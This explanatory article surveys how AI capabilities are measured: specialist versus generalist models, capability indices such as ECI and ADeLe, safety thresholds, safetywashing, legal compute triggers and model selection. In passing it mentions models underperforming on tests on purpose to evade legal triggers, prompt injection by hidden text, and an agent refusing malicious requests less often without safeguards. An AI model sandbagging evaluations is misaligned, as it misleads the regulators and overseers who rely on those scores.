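The second-to-last row shows that the same model can reach a higher level in both mathematics and science than training on either subject alone produced. The last row therefore doesn't show that gaining skill in mathematics always means losing skill in science.

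*To Mix or To Merge* compared five specialist models with a single model trained on all five fields together. Every model had 4 billion parameters and the same starting point.

| Test | Starting score | Specialist in that field | One model for all five fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 56.0 | 77.7 | 81.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v5) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
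| Following instructions (IFBench) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| Calling software tools (BFCL v3) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

The all-rounder beat the relevant specialist on six of the study's nine tests, although it was trained for 1,000 steps in total and each specialist for 400. It also scored about as well as a model that combined the five specialists, using 58.3% of the computing time.

Training an AI system on one skill can hinder or help another, depending on the combination. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that adding programming examples to puzzle training held back progress on puzzles, but adding mathematics examples to programming training improved programming.

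### Hard conflicts and limited budgets

Two skills are in hard conflict if no version of a model could have both. This can happen when the skills require different outputs for the same input. After the question "What is the capital of France?", a web page might continue with another quiz question, while a helpful assistant would answer "Paris". A model can't give a high probability to both continuations. But if the input shows whether the text is a quiz or a conversation, one model can learn both skills. Many apparent conflicts should disappear this way.

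Limited resources are a more common problem, and the first limit is the number of parameters. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 6 million parameters, enough to store about 1.5 to 3 megabytes, on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish. The model was so full that improving its Spanish further made its English worse. A model trained on far less text per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English, as long as training penalised changes to its predictions on text it had generated earlier. It had spare room partly because it had learned less to begin with.

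Skills also compete through the training data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analysed a simplified network that has room for a fixed number of features and learns the most useful ones first:

usefulness = frequency of the task × importance of the feature to that task

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If a feature's usefulness is its importance multiplied by its task's share of the data, the common task's first four features score 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature scores only 0.05. A network with room for four features would learn nothing about the rare task, even though it could learn that task easily on its own. It would learn the rare task's best feature if it had room for a fifth, or if the rare task's share of the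 data rose to 10%.

Real language models showed a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues inserted artificial tasks into the training data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. In small models, updates from ordinary text tended to undo what the model had learned about a rare task before the next example appeared.

Computing time is a third limited resource. A lower learning rate reduces forgetting, but halving it roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. Replay allows faster training without the usual forgetting, but requires processing extra text. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), combining replay with a penalty on changed predictions gave the same gains as ordinary fine-tuning with less than a seventh of the forgetting. Response time is also limited.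 A model that reasons for longer may solve harder problems, but it keeps the user waiting.

These limits can be tight, especially in a small model that has to run on a phone. But a developer can add parameters, data or computing time, whereas a sprinter has to run a marathon with the same muscles.

### The case for specialised systems

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that developers should build specialists. They point out that even human intelligence is specialised. Magnus Carlsen plays chess brilliantly for a human, but ordinary chess programs beat him easily, so people may just be bad at chess. Evolution prepared people for a narrow range of tasks, and they think their intelligence is general because they rarely notice what they cannot do.

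The paper's main AI example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than earlier systems did because its designers worked on that one problem. A system that also had to fold laundry would probably be worse at predicting protein shapes, since the two tasks would compete for capacity and pull training in different directions. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to do anything people do better than they can, and to do useful tasks they cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

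They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. These theorems prove that no method is better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally.

For example, a program might see the answers to three yes-or-no questions and have to guess the fourth. Whatever the first three answers are, exactly two of the 16 possible sets of four answers match them, one ending in yes and the other in no. If all 16 sets are equally likely, every guessing strategy is right half the time, whether it looks for patterns or tosses a coin.

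Realistic problems are nothing like this average. There are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white pictures on a 10 by 10 grid, and nearly all of them look like television static. A program can be better than its rivals at recognising every real object and still be no better on the theorem's average, because it is worse at finding patterns in static. The theorems therefore allow one system to be the best at mathematics, translation and vision together. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* similarly calls the theorems uninteresting as they stand, because nobody needs a system that performs well in every environment.

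Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. This separate argument assumes that every task needs its own energy. Training on logic puzzles improved performance in mathematics without using any of the mathematics data, so the assumption often fails.

### Armstrong's model

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, describes how specialists could win even if broad ability is valuable. Imagine that an AI has social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and that its power is the product of the three. Suppose the same effort could build any of these systems:

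| Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

Although multiplication punishes weaknesses, the specialist still wins because of how much ability the same effort buys when a developer concentrates on one area.

The result depends entirely on how much effort each level of skill is assumed to take. If the same effort could build a system with 14 in everything, its power would be 2,744 and the generalist would be more powerful. Armstrong offers the numbers as a possibility and does not estimate them from real systems.

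The model also needs an assumption about how specialists combine. Armstrong supposes that joining a (100, 5, 5) system to a (5, 100, 5) system might give only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone. If the two worked together perfectly, they would reach (100, 100, 5) and a power of 50,000. In this model, a team's value depends much more on how well its members cooperate than on how good each one is.

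Wei Dai, an early writer on AI risk, objected that evolution produced people, who can learn either chemical engineering or programming, rather than a separate species for each. Armstrong replied that most animal intelligence is highly specialised and that evolution may be a poor guide to AI. The training experiments are more direct evidence. *To Mix or To Merge* compared five specialists, each trained for 200 steps in one field, with a single model trained for 1,000 steps across all five. The total training was the same, but the single model was ahead by an average of 4.15 points.

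### Replies from defenders of general systems

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk accuse LeCun's side of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would perform well in every computable environment. Goldfeder and colleagues report the critics' argument that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

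Both points can be true because they concern different standards. A system that could learn to surpass people at everything people do would meet the standard set by LeCun and his co-authors, and most people would call it general. The practical disagreement is about whether one system can match specialized systems that had the same resources.

Dhar and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think that learning one skill can sometimes help with another. When a model learns n related tasks together, the mathematical limit on how much worse it can do on new examples than in training shrinks by a factor of about √n. With nine tasks, the limit is about a third as large. But a tighter limit does not guarantee better performance, and the result has little bearing on tasks with nothing in common.

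The five-field experiment supports the defenders for skills that a language model can share. It does not refute the AlphaFold example, because the five specialists shared a general design, while AlphaFold's designers built it for proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a general system might match a specialist by developing specialised parts inside itself. This is reasonable but makes their claim hard to test, since they could credit any successful generalist's results to hidden specialisation.

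### A team enters the decathlon

Many large models already contain specialised parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each piece of text to only a few groups of parameters. These groups need not correspond to subjects such as mathematics or law. A router can also choose between whole models, or between ways of using the same one. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that explicit reasoning can make models worse at following instructions, and it tests a classifier that decides whether a model should reason or answer directly. A system can also call a tool, such as a calculator, for work that its model does badly.

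A trade-off inside one model does not have to limit an AI system that sends each task to a different specialized model. Such a system resembles a team that enters the decathlon as one competitor but uses a different athlete for each event. Ten world-record holders would easily outscore any single decathlete, and the sprinter's weakness at distance running would not lower the team's total. The decathlon forbids substitutes, but people who use an AI system usually care only about the result.

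A team has costs of its own. Someone must build and store every specialist, and the router must choose well. If the right specialist scores a, the wrong one scores b and a single general model scores g, the team is better on average only if the router chooses correctly with a probability above

(g − b) / (a − b)

On the programming test in *To Mix or To Merge*, the programming specialist scored 65.0, the other four specialists averaged 60.3 and the all-rounder scored 63.2. To beat the all-rounder, a router choosing among the specialists would have to pick the right one more than about 62% of the time, and even a perfect router would gain only 1.8 points. Over all nine tests, sending every question to the specialist in its field would give an average of 60.2, slightly below the all-rounder's 61.2, because training in each field helped with the others.

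Using tools is also a skill in itself. In the same study, training on mathematics, programming, science or instructions alone changed the tool-calling score by no more than a point. Training that included tool use raised the score by about 9 points, and combining that training with the other fields raised it by nearly 11.

The team analogy works best when a job divides into separate tasks. It fits less well with planning a voyage like Columbus's, an example given by a reader of Armstrong's essay. The planner has to decide how much time to spend raising money, inspecting ships and testing the crew. Experts could advise on each task, but someone would still have to weigh their advice against the needs of the whole expedition.

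## What single scores and profiles predict, and which decisions they suit

A measure can fit old results well and still predict new ones badly, so a fair comparison of single scores and profiles needs results that neither was built from. These could be scores on an extra benchmark, a newly released model's scores, or answers to questions from an unfamiliar test.

### Predicting scores on other tests

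Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, report how well one capability number per model reproduces the models' scores on each benchmark. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. But they had used the same scores to estimate the capability numbers, so these figures measure fit rather than prediction.

Their comparison with METR's time horizon is a better test, because the horizon was not one of the 38 benchmarks. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, then applied it to the rest, with an R² of 0.85. Eighteen single benchmarks had enough models in common with METR for the same test, and their median R² was 0.62. Six had a higher R² than the combined score, but none of the six had results for more than 13 models.

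With an R² of 0.85, the typical prediction error is √0.15, or 39%, of the spread between models on the logarithmic scale. If time horizons typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, the predictions are typically off by a factor of about 2.4. The comparison also covers several years, and newer models do better on almost everything, so release dates alone would probably have predicted much of the variation in time horizons.

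The errors in the single number's predictions formed a pattern much like Claudiness. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, it predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Random errors would not depend on the developer in this way, so a second number should improve the predictions.

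In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) hid some of 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, then predicted them using different numbers of factors. Two factors gave the smallest error, and adding more made the predictions worse. Their final method starts from a model's average standing and a benchmark's average level, then corrects the estimate with two factors. When they hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 points.

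The first factor is general capability, and all 133 benchmarks have positive weights on it. The second has coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other. It may partly reflect the age of the tests, since AIME 2026 and another 2026 contest are at the mathematics end and several older coding tests are at the coding end.

Developers and customers most need predictions for new models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models using only older models' results and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the error on the unknown scores because they count each known score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, the median of the 25 errors is the third-smallest of the 15 real ones. The distortion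 is smaller with five known scores.

Predicting stronger models from weaker ones is harder. Kearns fitted each method to the bottom 80% of models on a task and used it to predict the top 20%. Squared error roughly doubled for predictions from model size alone. It rose by 62% for principal components and by 34% for the method that combines size with latent capabilities. The difference between the last two methods could be due to chance.

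### Predicting individual questions

A model's average score doesn't predict which questions it will get right. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark, the average alone gives every question the same 80% chance of being answered correctly. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with a particular task also needs information about the task.

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", supplies this by rating questions and models on the same 18 scales. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rubric for each scale. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A question gets 0 on a scale if it does not need that ability, and 5 or more if it needs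 a great deal of it.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To stop other demands from distorting the estimate, they counted a question rated 3 for reasoning only if none of its other demands was rated above 3.

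The ratings help explain why tests with similar labels give such different results. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model's ability level was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K question requires levels of only 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, while typical questions on the hard test require about 4 and sometimes 5.

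Zhou and colleagues trained a program for each model to estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's ratings, including one for how easy the answer is to guess. They compared it with two programs that used the question's text. They scored the programs by AUROC, the probability that a program gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random predictions give 0.5, and so does using the model's average score as the prediction for every question.

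| What the program used | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the question's demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The text, reduced to average word meanings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings helped most on unfamiliar benchmarks, where prediction is most useful. Their estimated chances were also more realistic. On new benchmarks they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned language model. (Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method as about 88% accurate, but that figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions.)

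The advantage was much smaller for models that reason before answering. In the model-by-model results of the 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues, predictions for the nine other models had an average AUROC of 0.77 on new benchmarks, against 0.69 when the fine-tuned language model made the predictions. For the six reasoning models, the figures were 0.70 and 0.68. Today's leading models all reason before answering, and the battery had few questions hard enough to challenge the best models of early 2025.

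The experiment also does not show that describing a model requires 18 separate scores. The programs learned how one model responded to the questions' demands, but were not given its ability profile. The preprint reports that six of the dimensions predicted about as well as the full set. A direct test would compare these programs with one that used a single difficulty rating for each question.

ADeLe has another advantage over indices such as the ECI. The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis cannot detect an ability that every model has or that none has. An ADeLe score comes only from one model's results on questions of known demand, so it does not change when other companies release models. But its accuracy depends on the quality of the rubrics and how well GPT-4o applies them.

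### Tracking the pace of progress

A composite score suits questions about the overall pace of progress because no single benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend over many years. Combining dozens of tests also partly cancels out the errors on individual ones.

Anthropic uses an index in this way in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, has a section on the "ECI capability trajectory". Anthropic's own version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the summary page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes.

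In a later card, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of eight of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The scores had risen by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, which came out afterwards, was only 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error. But Todd reports outside estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's public index.

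Both results can be right. The two indices use different benchmarks. Anthropic also compared the model with its own earlier models, whereas Epoch AI's trend follows the best models from any developer, so an unusually large improvement for one company can still be ordinary for the industry.

Detecting a change of pace is also less reliable than measuring a long trend. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress at a constant rate, their method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If the pace really doubled in one period out of five and the method always detected it, only about 40% of the accelerations it detected would be real.

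Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires more than a change in an index's slope, since AI must also have caused the change. An index might show that progress had doubled, but the cause could be extra computing power or more staff. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reported no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI.

METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 using evidence closer to the work itself. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of information from Anthropic and the model's results on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

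### Setting safety thresholds

Safety thresholds usually concern one dangerous ability, and an average can hide a change in it. If an index weights 40 tests equally, a 40-point jump on a test of weapons-related biology raises the index by only one point. Small gains on several tests of office work could raise it by the same amount.

Anthropic judges biology separately, with a lower threshold for help with making known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. It treats Opus 5.5 as having reached only the lower threshold. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Claude Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, including every cybersecurity test in the card, and was at least as good at AI research. But it had not improved on several biology weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts.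 In November 2026, the company also kept the more capable Mythos 5.2 below the higher threshold.

Ranking AI systems by their worst score makes sense if a dangerous project needs every step to succeed. But a low worst score is less reassuring when the user can supply what the model lacks. A trained biologist might need help with only one step, and a model could provide it while failing at the others. Evaluators therefore need to know which abilities are weak and who could make up for them, which neither an average nor a minimum score shows.

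The separate judgement also affects what Anthropic releases. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The underlying model's single score on a general index would not show where it needs safeguards.

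### Safety scores that follow capability

Some tests that developers present as measures of safety mostly measure general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with a general capability score across dozens of models and found that many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with it. A developer could therefore train a larger model, get a higher safety score and report progress on safety without having done any safety work, which the paper calls safetywashing.

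Later evidence is more mixed. Of the 133 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos analysed, the one labelled "Safety" had one of the five smallest weights on general capability, though still a positive one. Claude Opus 5.5 is more capable than Claude Opus 5, and it did as well or better on every reported test of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker uses hidden text to try to take control of a model. But it gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often. When working as an agent without its usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

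One way to separate safety from capability is to compare a model with others of similar capability. Suppose a new model scores 70 on a safety test, up from its predecessor's 60, but equally capable models average 72 on the same test. The new model is safer than the old one by this test, but no safer than we would expect from its greater capability.

Safety scores are useful both with and without an adjustment for capability. If better understanding helps a model spot a hidden attack, users are safer, and subtracting the effect of capability would hide that benefit. The adjusted score is more useful for judging whether a developer's safety work achieved anything. Neither score shows whether the gain in safety is large enough to offset the harm a more capable model could do.

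### Legal triggers

A legal trigger has to be easy to check and hard to dispute. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses the amount of computation in a model's training. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such risks, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

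Computing power is a rough proxy for ability. Ho and colleagues relate the two by

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

where b rises as training methods improve. Their average estimate of k is 0.168, so ten times as much computing power adds 0.39 to capability. On the same scale, GPT-5 is 0.56 above GPT-4.5. They also estimate that b rises by about 0.30 a year, which means that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. After two years, a developer could match a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations with about 3 × 10²³, well below the legal line. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year.

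A capability index would be closer than computing power to what the law is concerned with, but it would make a worse automatic trigger. The ADeLe Team notes that the ECI's scale depends on which models and benchmarks it includes, and both change every few months. An unchanged model could cross a legal threshold because Epoch AI had added a benchmark. Developers could also lower a score by making a model underperform during tests. They can estimate computing power before training begins, and it does not depend on anyone else's models. Computing power therefore works better for deciding which models to examine than for judging what they can do.

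### Choosing a model for a job

A general index can narrow a long list of models to a few candidates. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictions ranked two models correctly on a benchmark 92% of the time when the models' true scores were at least five points apart. When they included closer pairs, the figure fell to 84%.

A narrower index is better when a job needs a particular skill. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software engineering than their general ECI suggested. A company that used the general ECI to choose a programming assistant could have ranked Claude too low. The general ECI also overstated Claude's mathematical ability, but that gap was shrinking, and the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores.

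A benchmark's name is a poor guide to the skill it tests. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks demand with what their designers said they measure. On its strict measure of agreement, nine scored 0% and the best scored 40%. Even a benchmark that resembles the job may not predict performance on it. METR's time horizon rests largely on software tasks, as does SWE-bench Verified, but when Ho and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified to predict the time horizon, the results were worse than guessing the average time horizon for every model. Few models had both results, so the failure may be due more to the small sample than to the benchmark.

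A test made from the company's own work avoids much of this uncertainty, but a small test is noisy. With n tasks and a true success rate of p, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If an index predicts performance on the job with a typical error of σ, the company's test is more accurate when

n > p(1 − p) / σ²

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a median error of 4.6 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.8 points if errors follow a normal distribution. For a model that succeeds 70% of the time, the company's own test becomes more accurate than the prediction at about 45 tasks. Fewer tasks would be enough if the job is harder to predict than a public benchmark, as unusual work probably is. The tasks must be typical of the job, and someone must be able to mark the answers reliably.

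Separating two close candidates takes many more tasks. If two models succeed on about 70% of tasks and their success rates differ by three percentage points, each would need its own set of roughly 1,900 tasks before the gap was twice its standard error. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces that number, because some of the chance variation in task difficulty cancels out. If the company cannot run a test that large, price and speed are better reasons to choose between the models than a small lead on the test or the index.
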